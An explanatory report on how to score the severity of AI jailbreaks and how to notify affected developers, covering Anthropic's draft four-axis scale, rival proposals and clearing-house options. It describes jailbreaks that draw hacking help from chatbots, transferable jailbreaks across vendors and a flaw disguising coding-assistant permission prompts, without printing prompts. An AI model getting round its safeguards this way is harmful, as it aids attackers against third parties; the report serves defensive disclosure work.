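The software industry has used a score of this kind, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), for two decades. It rates a bug from 0 to 10 using a handful of questions. Some concern how hard the bug is to exploit, such as whether an attacker can reach it over the internet, needs a login, or has to trick a victim into opening a file. Others concern how far the attacker could read data, change it or stop the system from working. A published formula weighs the answers, so people who give the same answers get the same score.

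| Bug | Score in CVSS version 3.1 | Band |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone on the internet can read a server's confidential files | 7.5 | High |
| Anyone with an ordinary user's login can read them | 6.5 | Medium |
| Log4Shell, a 2021 bug that let strangers take over a server and reach other systems from it | 10.0 | Critical |

These questions don't suit jailbreaks well because they concern damage to the vulnerable system. A chatbot that explains how to write ransomware loses no data and keeps running normally, and the harm falls on the people the ransomware is used against.

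The basic CVSS score also leaves out how likely attackers are to use a bug. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) therefore also draws lessons from two newer systems. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the chance that attackers will use a bug within 30 days. Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) replaces the score with a short series of questions that lead to a recommended action, such as fixing the bug immediately.

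### Anthropic's draft scale

Anthropic outlined its criteria on 30 June and followed them with a fuller draft, which SecurityBrief UK covered on 3 July. Anthropic developed the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other members of Project Glasswing, its programme for giving selected organisations access to Mythos. The scale covers only hacking, and a grader scores each jailbreak on four axes.

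| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools already available | Widely available tools, including weaker AI models, can do the same | The model produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many |
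| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works from one prompt, on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | It takes months of specialist work to find, or a trusted reporter has kept it secret | It is already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

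Capability gain concerns skill at hacking, while ease of weaponisation concerns skill at prompting. A jailbreak that takes an expert prompter a day to get working, but then produces an exploit that would have taken a good hacker a month, would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponisation. A one-line prompt that produces only beginners' material would have the opposite scores.

The quality of the output also affects capability gain. If a jailbroken model lists 50 supposed vulnerabilities and only three are real, the attacker needs expertise to pick out the three. Anthropic lowers the score in such cases because the jailbreak was supposed to replace that expertise.

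The grader adds the four scores, and the total gives a level from 0 to 4. Anthropic calls the levels none (or informational), low, medium, high and critical, much like the bands in CVSS. The company intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If "several" means four, a level 4 jailbreak would be 64 times as serious as a level 1.

Adding the scores makes sense if each point multiplies the danger by a fixed amount. If each point tripled the danger, for example, three extra points would multiply it by 27. But a zero would leave the danger unchanged, so a jailbreak that gave attackers no new ability could still reach a high total by being broad, easy and public. To prevent this, Anthropic has the grader stop and record level 0 if capability gain is zero.

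The total is also a minimum. Graders can raise the level if they think the sum understates the risk, but they cannot lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it:

- The jailbreak has produced something dangerous enough on its own, such as a new critical vulnerability in widely used software.
- The developer will need a long time to fix the jailbreak because it exploits a fundamental ability of the model.
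- The jailbreak becomes much more dangerous in combination with others that the developer has not yet fixed.

None of the four axes covers whether attackers are already using a jailbreak, yet Anthropic's example of the most severe class is a jailbreak that someone is using to devastating effect on power grids or banks. Graders would have to raise the level to account for active use, much as software teams read a CVSS score alongside an EPSS estimate.

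### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a vulnerability in Log4j, a free component that many Java programs use to keep logs. An attacker could take over a server by sending it a short piece of text that the server would log. The bug became public in December 2021.

In Anthropic's hypothetical case, a jailbreak gets a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool or model can. Capability gain would be high, because no scanner would show the attacker this way into a vast number of servers. The other axes depend on the technique. If it works only for finding Log4Shell, breadth is zero, and if a trusted reporter has kept it secret, discoverability is zero too. The total could then look modest for one of the most serious bugs on record. A grader could raise the level, since Log4Shell fits the first example Anthropic gives of a reason to do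 so.

Now suppose a jailbreak gets a current model to find the same bug. Log4Shell is well known and every scanner detects it, so the capability gain is zero and the grader records level 0. The model did essentially the same thing in both cases, but the level changed because other tools can now find the bug.

Log4Shell still has a CVSS score of 10.0, because an unpatched server is as exposed as it was in 2021. A hospital that runs such a server needs that score, but an AI developer deciding whether to call in its engineers at night needs to know what a jailbreak adds to the tools attackers already have.

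A CJS level therefore needs a date, because a jailbreak that Anthropic rates level 3 in July could be level 0 by the following spring if a model that anyone can use can do the same work by then. The Log4Shell example also leaves out the period when one expensive tool can find a bug and the free ones cannot. Graders would have to decide whether such a tool counts as widely available.

Anthropic applies a similar baseline to its safeguards. It aims to stop Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot find. It thinks finding the rest mostly helps defenders.

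### The Frontier Model Forum's proposal

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own rating system. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded this industry group in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, Ferreira (2026) compares the system to CVSS and says it grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely resemble the first three axes of Anthropic's draft. A Forum standard could also cover more developers, since Anthropic had not named OpenAI or Meta among its partners.

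Discoverability, the fourth axis in Anthropic's draft, is the hardest to defend in a rating that companies use to set priorities. A dangerous jailbreak scores zero on that axis if its finder reports it only to the model's developer, and gets the top score if the finder posts it on social media. The score is a reasonable estimate of how soon attackers will have the technique, but it makes a privately reported jailbreak look less urgent, and that jailbreak may not stay secret. Pliny the Liberator, for example, had independently found a jailbreak similar to Barton-Cooper's.

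A company could avoid this problem by keeping discoverability out of the severity score and using it to set the deadline for a fix. A secret jailbreak and a public one would then get the same severity score, but the developer would have less time to fix the public one.

### Would two graders agree?

CVSS graders answer fairly narrow questions, such as whether an attacker needs a login, while someone grading a jailbreak has to judge how much a model's answer would help an expert. Anthropic presented its scale as an early draft and did not report having several people score the same jailbreaks, so it is unknown how consistent the scores would be.

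FAR.AI's automated grader only had to decide whether an answer was a successful jailbreak, and it missed almost a quarter of the successful jailbreaks that staff had identified. The CJS scale is harder to apply because it requires four judgements, each with several possible scores. If two graders gave the same score on each axis 80 per cent of the time, independently of the other axes, they would match on all four 41 per cent of the time. They would agree on the final level more often, because several totals fall within the same level.

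The zero rule can turn a small disagreement between graders into a large difference in severity level. Suppose a jailbreak is public, easy to use and effective against many targets. One grader thinks it saves an expert a little time and gives it one point for capability gain. Another thinks ordinary scanners do just as well and gives it zero, which makes the overall rating level 0. The first grader adds nearly full marks from the other three axes and may end up several levels higher.

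Graders who disagree about a score can find the cause more easily if the score is built from smaller judgements. *JADES* (2025) describes an automated method that splits a harmful question into weighted sub-questions. Other models pick out the sentences that answer each sub-question and score them on a five-point scale, from 0 ("not answered at all") to 1 ("perfectly answered"). If three sub-questions have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and score 1, 0.5 and 0, the whole answer gets 0.65.

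This method measures how completely the model answered the question. To judge capability gain, a grader would also have to know whether an attacker could get the same answer from a search engine or a textbook.

Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026), in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, advise testers to agree first on what counts as a violation and to score the request separately from the answer. With a single score, a request for ransomware that gets a vague reply and an innocent request that gets a working exploit might be marked the same, though the developer would need to fix different things. They also advise testing the model as a coding agent, since attackers use it that way, and having security experts judge whether what it builds is dangerous. That would probably give better scores than reading chat transcripts, but each score would cost more.

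### When the developer is the grader

A developer is well placed to grade jailbreaks of its own model. It can run the model without safeguards for comparison, and its staff know what the classifiers should have caught. But a high score costs the developer money and embarrasses it.

In the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic tried the exploit from Amazon's report on eight weaker models, and all of them reproduced it. On the scale Anthropic published days later, Amazon's finding would probably score zero for capability gain and therefore be rated level 0. Anthropic may have been right about the jailbreak, and anyone with access to those models and the report could check. But it drafted the scale after a dispute about its own product, and the scale favours its side.

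A score of zero should require tests on tasks beyond the examples in the report, to address the officials' worry about harder targets. The developer should list the tasks it tried.

The rule against lowering a level offers limited protection against a biased developer, because the developer chooses the four scores that make up the total, and a zero for capability gain ends the grading. Its choice of comparison tools may therefore matter more than anything else in the process. A company that compares its jailbroken model with the best tool on the market will find a smaller gain than one that compares it with a typical tool.

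A public scale would partly meet Barton-Cooper and Gleave's request that companies publish their grading criteria. The finder could submit a score with reasons, and the developer could reply with its own score and name the tools it used for comparison. For years, the US National Vulnerability Database published its own CVSS scores beside those of software makers, so readers could see when the two differed.

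The companies could also test how well their graders agree. Members of the Frontier Model Forum already share collections of jailbreaks under an information-sharing agreement, according to its *Progress Update*. Graders at each company could score the same 50 jailbreaks, without seeing the others' scores. The set would include some jailbreaks of each company's own models, so the results would show whether companies consistently rate these as less severe than their rivals do.

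FAR.AI's leaderboard estimates what an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, which gives a check that does not rely on developers' judgement. But that cost describes a model's safeguards as a whole, so it would not help a triage team rank two jailbreaks of the same model.

### When rival models share the weakness

A jailbreak's capability gain depends partly on what help other companies' models will give. Oathout and colleagues tested models with 1,849 prompts that asked for help with malicious hacking. The leading open-weight model gave an answer that broke the testers' rules 44 per cent of the time. Every closed model from a leading developer did so less than 16 per cent of the time, and the best two did so less than 1 per cent of the time.

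An attacker gains little by jailbreaking a closed model to do a task that an open-weight model will do equally well for anyone who asks. The closed model's developer can reasonably give such a jailbreak low priority. But a closed model might do the task much better, and a violation rate measures only how often a model complies, so a grader would have to compare the quality of the results.

The Frontier Model Forum's members had recognised the problem of choosing a baseline before Anthropic drafted its scale. The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) calls it an open question that might benefit from common industry practices. The Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) adds that today's advanced abilities may later become routine defensive practice. That gives companies a reason to update the baseline, but it does not settle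 which models to include.

The choice of baseline matters most for transferable jailbreaks. Suppose the same prompt gets the models of five companies to produce an exploit that no other tool can produce. Each company could point out that the other four models are widely available and do the same thing, and record a capability gain of zero. All five would file the jailbreak at level 0, although together their models had given attackers something new. If one company fixed its model, attackers would move to the other four, so no company would have much reason to fix its model first.

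Graders could prevent this by leaving out every model that the same jailbreak affects and asking what an attacker could do if all five companies had blocked it. A company that tested only its own model could not apply this rule, because it would not know which other models are affected.

0DIN, Mozilla's bounty programme, takes nearly the opposite approach. Its *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a score from 0 to 10, called JEF, which rises with the number of models and vendors that a technique affects. In the five-company example, the relative scores could all be zero while the JEF score went up. JEF is therefore a better guide to how many companies need to act, but it would also give a high score to a technique that worked everywhere and gave attackers no new information.

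FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* proposes a fixed minimum, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which consists entirely of defences that leading developers already use in their products. A company that fell short of such a standard could not excuse itself by pointing to a weaker rival. Every developer could be expected to meet at least this standard and to use a severity score to decide which flaws to repair first.

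### A separate scale for biology

If graders applied the CJS scale to biology unchanged, they would probably underrate some dangerous jailbreaks. Anthropic gives its highest marks for capability gain only to jailbreaks that help experts as well as novices. In biology, however, Sharma and colleagues worried most about people without scientific training when they built Anthropic's classifiers. A jailbreak that brought thousands of untrained people up to the level of a competent graduate student might get only a middling score, even though it greatly increased the number of people able to try to make a biological weapon.

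A moving baseline is also less reassuring in biology. By the time every scanner could detect Log4Shell, defenders had the same scanners and server owners could install a patch. Instructions for making a pathogen could become just as widely available without making anyone safer. A jailbreak that repeated them would add little to what attackers already had. A developer should still be slower to dismiss it, because it might save an attacker time or correct mistakes in the public version.

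Breadth would also need a different definition. A hacking technique does more damage if it works on many targets, whereas someone making a biological weapon needs help with every stage of a single project. Anthropic's draft partly allows for this, since one reason it gives for valuing breadth is that a broad jailbreak can cover several necessary steps. A scale for biological weapons could count the stages of one project that a jailbreak covers and give the most weight to the hardest.

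Graders would also find biological answers harder to check. A tester can run an exploit on a spare computer within minutes, but graders would not make a pathogen to test the instructions. Specialists have to judge the answers by reading them, and they may disagree about steps that no one has tried.

The Frontier Model Forum already treats the two fields separately when it considers which abilities make a model dangerous. Its *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) explains several ways to decide when a developer must take further action. One is a capability threshold, a specific ability that could create unacceptable risk in a particular threat scenario without effective safeguards. A biological severity scale could start from the same scenarios and measure how much of the dangerous ability a jailbreak unlocks.

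0DIN instead uses one score for many subjects. According to its *JEF Framework Expansion Giving Back to the AI Safety Community*, the programme began with four tests, covering making crystal meth, making nerve agents, reproducing a Harry Potter book and censorship about Tiananmen Square. After a year of submissions, 0DIN's staff concluded that attackers reuse one technique across many subjects, and they expanded the set to seven tests, including fentanyl and anthrax.

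The anthrax test checks for particular production steps and numerical details, and 0DIN accepts a submission that scores at least 70 per cent. Such a program should give the same answer the same score every time, which avoids disagreement between graders. But it cannot show that the instructions would work, and a technique's score on a novel indicates little about the harm it could do with a nerve agent.

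One compromise would be to use the same five levels in every field but define the axes separately for each. An official told that a jailbreak was level 3 would then know how urgently to respond, while biologists and security engineers would each decide what counts as level 3 in their own field.

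## August to December 2026: who should notify the affected developers

When a jailbreak works on several companies' models, someone has to tell all of them. By August 2026, researchers, companies and officials had tried or proposed five ways to do this. The finder can notify every developer, or the first developer to hear can warn the others. An independent clearing house or a government agency can receive the report and pass it on. The finder can also publish the jailbreak immediately, which informs attackers at the same time as developers.

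### The finder notifies every developer

This happens by default, and it can work. In July 2026 the security company Wiz published GhostApproval, a flaw in six AI coding assistants. These tools ask permission before they change certain files, but a malicious project could disguise what the user was approving. According to *Policy Pulse*, Amazon and Cursor had fixed their assistants and had CVE numbers for the flaw, Google had fixed its assistant, and Augment and Windsurf were still working on fixes. Anthropic disputed that the flaw was a vulnerability, although it had added a relevant warning to its assistant nine days before Wiz's report arrived.

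Wiz had the staff to pursue six vendors, and it had found a kind of software bug that security programmes accept. Someone who finds a jailbreak often has neither advantage. The finder also decides which models to test, so a hobbyist who pays for two chatbots may never learn that the jailbreak works on a third. Two people who find the same jailbreak may set different publication dates. A finder who took part in a private bounty may need the sponsor's permission to warn anyone else.

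### Developers warn each other

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* sets out the main terms of a deal that its members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed in March 2025. They may share weaknesses in models, including jailbreaks; threats, such as attempts to steal a model; and evidence that a model has dangerous abilities. Sharing is voluntary, open only to members, and limited to serious risks to national security and public safety, such as biological weapons and advanced hacking. A jailbreak that got several chatbots to encourage self-harm would probably fall outside the agreement.

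The Forum had already tried this informally. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks, the Forum arranged for researchers at the other companies to hear about them.

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum reported that the shared information had helped members improve their safeguards. It also planned a trial with outside companies, starting with other leading AI developers. It did not say how many jailbreaks members had shared or how quickly they had acted on them. The Future of Life Institute (2025) had said that details of how the agreement was implemented and used were unclear, and a commenter in the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* pointed out that the agreement's full text is not public. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want members to use the agreement heavily and to publish how much they use it.

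The arrangement sends the report to a handful of companies with security teams, and the lawyers have already worked out how to protect trade secrets. But it depends on the first developer testing its rivals' models, or at least suspecting that they share the flaw, and then choosing to tell them.

Competition law may make that developer hesitate. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that the law is too unclear for company lawyers to let researchers contact their counterparts at a rival directly. Each contact may need a legal review, which a busy researcher may not bother to request. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, testified that members had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law". He was talking about distillation, which means training a model on the answers of another company's model, so his remark is only indirect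 evidence about jailbreaks.

Four members of Congress from both parties introduced a bill on 23 July that would remove some of the doubt. The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act would protect companies that share information to address listed risks, including help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons. A company would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and solely to address those risks. The Just Security article, whose writers had developed a similar proposal, favours the bill and cites a precedent from ordinary cybersecurity. US agencies said in 2014 that competition law should not stop companies from sharing threat information, and Congress wrote that protection into law 20 months later.

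The bill would also cover small developers. Just Security notes that SpaceXAI, all start-ups and the Chinese developers are outside the Forum.

### An independent clearing house

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an organisation to handle the whole process, from submission to notification. Anyone could submit a jailbreak at any time of year after an identity check, under secrecy terms that allowed later publication. Staff would score the jailbreak against one rubric, written with input from all the leading developers, and outside specialists would check whether answers that looked dangerous really were dangerous. The organisation would then notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under an embargo that gave developers a reasonable period for repairs.

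The organisation could also store jailbreak examples for developers to train their safety classifiers on. After the embargo, the finder could publish with credit and collect a bounty funded by the participating companies. The organisation would publish how often people found jailbreaks in each model, how severe they were and how long the repairs took.

In 2025, researchers proposed a coordination centre that would have routed reports and managed delays. The main additions here are grading and payment. Because one grader would know every affected model, developers could no longer score a shared jailbreak at zero on the grounds that it also works on rivals' models.

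The organisation could not order companies to repair flaws, so it would put pressure on them mainly by publishing their repair times. There is some reason to expect this to work, since Arora and colleagues found that software vendors patched faster once a bug was public. However, jailbreaks are harder to repair than most bugs, and a company that already does badly in public tests may not care if its slow repair times are published too.

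Identity checks would also deter some finders, since several well-known jailbreakers use pseudonyms. The clearing house could take anonymous reports, as FLARE-AI does, without paying for them, although Barton-Cooper and Gleave do not suggest this.

They list SecureBio and Guidelight among the organisations whose proposals overlap with theirs. They also name SecureBio's BioTIER as a standard that a biology rubric could draw on. It classifies biological topics in detail and tests whether models refuse questions about the dangerous ones. An earlier proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, would have set up a clearing house for evidence that a model had developed a dangerous or defensively useful ability. The clearing house would have alerted the government to the ability whether or not anyone had got past a safeguard.

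Two existing organisations do parts of the job. The CERT Coordination Center, an experienced coordinator, notified seven companies of two transferable jailbreaks in 2025, but it sent the notices over 33 days rather than all at once.

Mozilla's 0DIN is a commercial version. One record on its public list covers a low-severity jailbreak that affected 13 models from seven developers, including Alibaba, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The disclosure date is 14 July 2025 and the publication date is 12 February 2026. The affected models include GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released between those dates. Either the warning had not reached the right people at OpenAI, or they had not acted on it before the release.

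### A government clearing house

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury 30 days to set up an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with the NSA and CISA. Under section 2(d), the clearinghouse coordinates scanning for "software vulnerabilities", confirms them, and helps to prioritise repairs and distribute patches. Companies take part voluntarily. The order does not mention flaws in AI, and the law-firm alert *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) describes the clearinghouse as a place to share vulnerabilities that AI models have identified.

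The order does not define "software vulnerability", so a lawyer could argue that the term covers jailbreaks because a chatbot is software. The rest of the section does not fit that reading well, because nobody can distribute a patch for a jailbreak. GhostApproval would fit the section well, because it is a bug in an AI product and has CVE numbers and ordinary fixes.

The government launched the clearing house as Gold Eagle on 14 July, and the White House (2026) announced that it was already taking in vulnerabilities. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted that officials had not specified which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. In August CISA added a tool that spots duplicate reports and helps confirm genuine ones, according to Jamison's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI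 Vulnerability Reporting* (2026).

*AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts considered the government's promises overblown, though they said the clearinghouse might help organisations decide what to patch first. Before the launch, Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, warned that the clearinghouse could function "like a committee" and stall once it had collected the information.

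Gold Eagle would be poorly suited to handling jailbreak reports even with a wider remit, because it already has more software bugs than anyone can repair. According to *Policy Pulse*, participants in Anthropic's Project Glasswing had reported 2,300 vulnerabilities in open-source software by 26 August, of which 421 (about 18 per cent) were known to have patches. Jailbreak reports would compete with software bugs for the same analysts' time.

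Officials will hear about some jailbreaks from Anthropic, which has promised to tell them about significant ones. By September, Gold Eagle was sending reports to CERT/CC's VINCE platform. If officials later decided to handle model flaws, they could send reports of those through VINCE too.

The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed a government process for jailbreaks in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), which appeared while Fable 5 was offline. The NSA and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would take in each report, reproduce the attack and variants of it, and test it on models from across the industry. They would rate its severity by how many subjects it covers, whether it works in long automated tasks, how dangerous the answers are, and how many people could obtain it. They would share the results within the government and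 decide when the finding could become public. They would also meet developers monthly to discuss whether attackers or defenders were ahead.

Testing each attack on many models would answer the officials' question about Fable 5, which was whether the method went further than the reported examples, and would identify every affected developer. But the proposal covers sharing within the US government in more detail than notice to companies, and does not specify that every affected developer would be notified at the same time.

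Companies and finders may also be wary of an agency that can take a product off the market. In June, a report that reached officials led to a shutdown within about a day. A developer that expected the same would have reason to fix its own model quietly, without mentioning that its rivals might share the flaw. GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* makes the same point about the software clearing house, whose success depends on whether industry trusts it enough to share information.

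### The finder publishes at once

Security researchers have long argued over immediate publication, which they call full disclosure. It reaches developers the finder could not have listed, including start-ups, foreign developers and companies that have built a model into their products without announcing it. It also prevents companies from burying the report and coordinators from losing it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who oppose the practice for dangerous jailbreaks, acknowledge that many jailbreakers already post their findings on X. They also cite an independent researcher's recent publication of six Microsoft vulnerabilities as an example of what can happen when vendors threaten researchers or break promises to them.

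The argument for publication depends on whether attackers already have the jailbreak. If a developer would take 45 days to block a jailbreak it heard about privately, and publicity made it work two and a half times as fast, as Arora and colleagues measured for software, it would finish in 18 days. Publication would then cut the remaining time for criminals already using the jailbreak from 45 days to 18, but if nobody else knew about it, publication would give criminals 18 days that they would not otherwise have had.

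A finder can seldom tell which case applies. When a software bug becomes public, customers can switch off the affected feature while they wait for a patch, but the victims of a criminal who uses a chatbot can't protect themselves that way. Immediate publication therefore makes sense for jailbreaks that attackers already use or that unlock nothing dangerous. For others, a finder whom a company has ignored can publish the results and withhold the prompt, as Barton-Cooper did. This puts pressure on the company and gives attackers much less help.

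### One jailbreak under each arrangement

Suppose a researcher finds a prompt that gets detailed hacking help from the invented chatbots Fern and Tarn, whose makers belong to the Frontier Model Forum. The prompt also works on Wren, from an American start-up, and Heron, an open-weight model from a Chinese company, but the researcher has not tried either. The researcher reports to Fern's maker first if the arrangement requires a choice, and otherwise plans to publish a description on day 90. The timeline is also invented, and it assumes the clearing house takes four days to test other models.

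| Arrangement | Makers of Fern and Tarn | Maker of Wren | Maker of Heron | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finder notifies everyone | Day 1, if both have a suitable channel | Day 90 | Day 90 | Day 90 |
| Forum members warn each other | Fern's maker on day 1; Tarn's around day 10, if Fern's maker shares the report | Only if the Forum's trial includes it | Probably not before publication | When the terms of Fern's programme allow it |
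| Independent clearing house | Day 5 | Day 5 | Day 5 | Day 90 |
| Gold Eagle | Probably no notice, as jailbreaks appear to be out of scope | Same | Same | No set date |
| CNAS's process | When the agencies decide, after testing | Same | Doubtful | When the agencies authorise it |
| Immediate publication | Day 1 | Day 1 | Day 1 | Day 1, including attackers |

When the finder does all the testing and notifying, the makers of Wren and Heron learn of the flaw on the same day as the attackers. The clearing house gives them 85 days' private notice because its staff try the prompt on models the finder didn't consider. Any body that did this testing could offer the same benefit, including CERT/CC if its analysts routinely tried reported prompts on other models.

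An independent clearing house therefore looks like the best main channel, but it need not replace the others. A developer that found a dangerous jailbreak in its own tests could warn the other Forum members the same day and send the report to the clearing house for everyone else. Government agencies could receive the serious cases without controlling who else is told. This conclusion is weaker because it compares plans for a clearing house with arrangements that people have already used. Nobody has shown that an organisation could test dozens of models in four days, or that the companies would respond to it.

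### Theft and money

A clearing house would hold working jailbreaks for many companies' models, which would make it a target for thieves. 0DIN already has such a store, with 92 published and 795 unpublished reports according to its *Public Disclosures*. Members of the Forum also exchange collections of jailbreaks already, and a thief could target any member, but the clearing house would hold the latest unrepaired ones in a single place.

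FLARE-AI avoids the problem by keeping no copy of a report. A clearing house needs a copy while it coordinates a repair, but it could delete each prompt afterwards and keep only the score and the dates. Developers would then store the prompts they need for retesting. The shared training sets that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose would conflict with this, because the clearing house would have to keep thousands of examples. Keeping them in a separate store, open only to vetted engineers at the companies, would limit the damage from a single break-in.

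Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the participating companies to fund the bounties, which could cost each company less than running its own programme. If five companies' models shared a jailbreak that earned a $50,000 prize, the current reward in OpenAI's biology programme, each could contribute $10,000. But charging by the number of jailbreaks found would cost the companies with the weakest safeguards most, and the organisation most needs those companies to join. A fee based on revenue would avoid this, although a company that paid nothing would still receive the warnings.

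0DIN covers some of its costs by selling early access to reports. It promises customers "hundreds of days" before publication, which they can use to protect their own products. But each new customer is another organisation that knows about a jailbreak before everyone has repaired it, and 0DIN earns more by telling more organisations and publishing later.

Public money could also fund a clearing house. CISA, for example, sponsors CERT/CC's vulnerability notes, including the one on the 2025 jailbreaks. But a clearing house that depended on one government's budget would be less independent, and foreign companies might trust it less.

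### Rivals, start-ups and foreign developers

Companies that would not warn each other could still use a clearing house, because the finder sends it the report directly. But they may refuse to join because its statistics would show which of them fixed jailbreaks slowly. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that each company publicly promise to adopt a shared severity scale if its competitors do, so that none has to go first. The same conditional promise could work for membership. A clearing house can also notify companies that have not joined, as CERT/CC did in 2025, but it cannot expect them to pay or reply quickly.

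Small developers would gain most from free notice. A start-up outside the Forum may have one person responsible for safety and no contacts at the larger companies. It may also need more help fixing the flaw, such as shared training examples.

Chinese developers are harder to notify. DeepSeek replied to CERT/CC in 2025, so at least one of them will answer a neutral coordinator. But a US agency may be reluctant to notify some of them. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, has accused Moonshot of using distillation from Fable to develop Kimi K3. An agency that believed this would be unlikely to send Moonshot a prompt that unlocks Fable's hacking skills, even if the same prompt worked on Kimi.

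Leaving the developer of an open-weight model out of a notice may do less harm than leaving out other developers. In SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, even the best-scoring open-weight model refused fewer than half of the prompts about dangerous biological topics, so an attacker using one often needs no jailbreak. Notice would still be of some use, so a coordinator could tell the developer once the makers of the closed models had blocked the jailbreak prompt, when a leak would do less harm. Developers would then get notice at different times, and the open-weight developer could fairly complain that its users had waited longer for protection.

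### How long to keep the secret

Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask for a limited embargo but do not specify its length. The 90 days customary in software would have been enough for the Fable 5 repair but might be too short for a company that had to retrain a model.

A longer embargo also gives others more time to find the same jailbreak. If the chance of someone finding it were 0.5 per cent a day, the cumulative chance would be about 36 per cent after 90 days and 59 per cent after 180. The daily chance may be rising. CNAS writes that jailbreaks have become easier to find because the UK AI Security Institute developed an automated search method in February 2026 that needs only a model's responses.

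A coordinator could therefore set a separate date for each step. It might give companies 30 days to put a temporary block in place and let the finder publish a general description after 90 days, while the companies continued the slower work of retraining. The full prompt could stay secret for longer, or permanently if it unlocked weapons information and still worked on models in circulation. Finders would get credit on a known date, which no company could postpone by saying that its retraining was unfinished.

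The coordinator would still have to decide what to do when four companies had blocked a jailbreak by day 90 and the fifth had not. Naming the fifth would put pressure on it but also show attackers whose models were still vulnerable. The coordinator could publish the description on time, withhold each company's repair record until the fifth had blocked the jailbreak, and set a final date after which it would name the company anyway.
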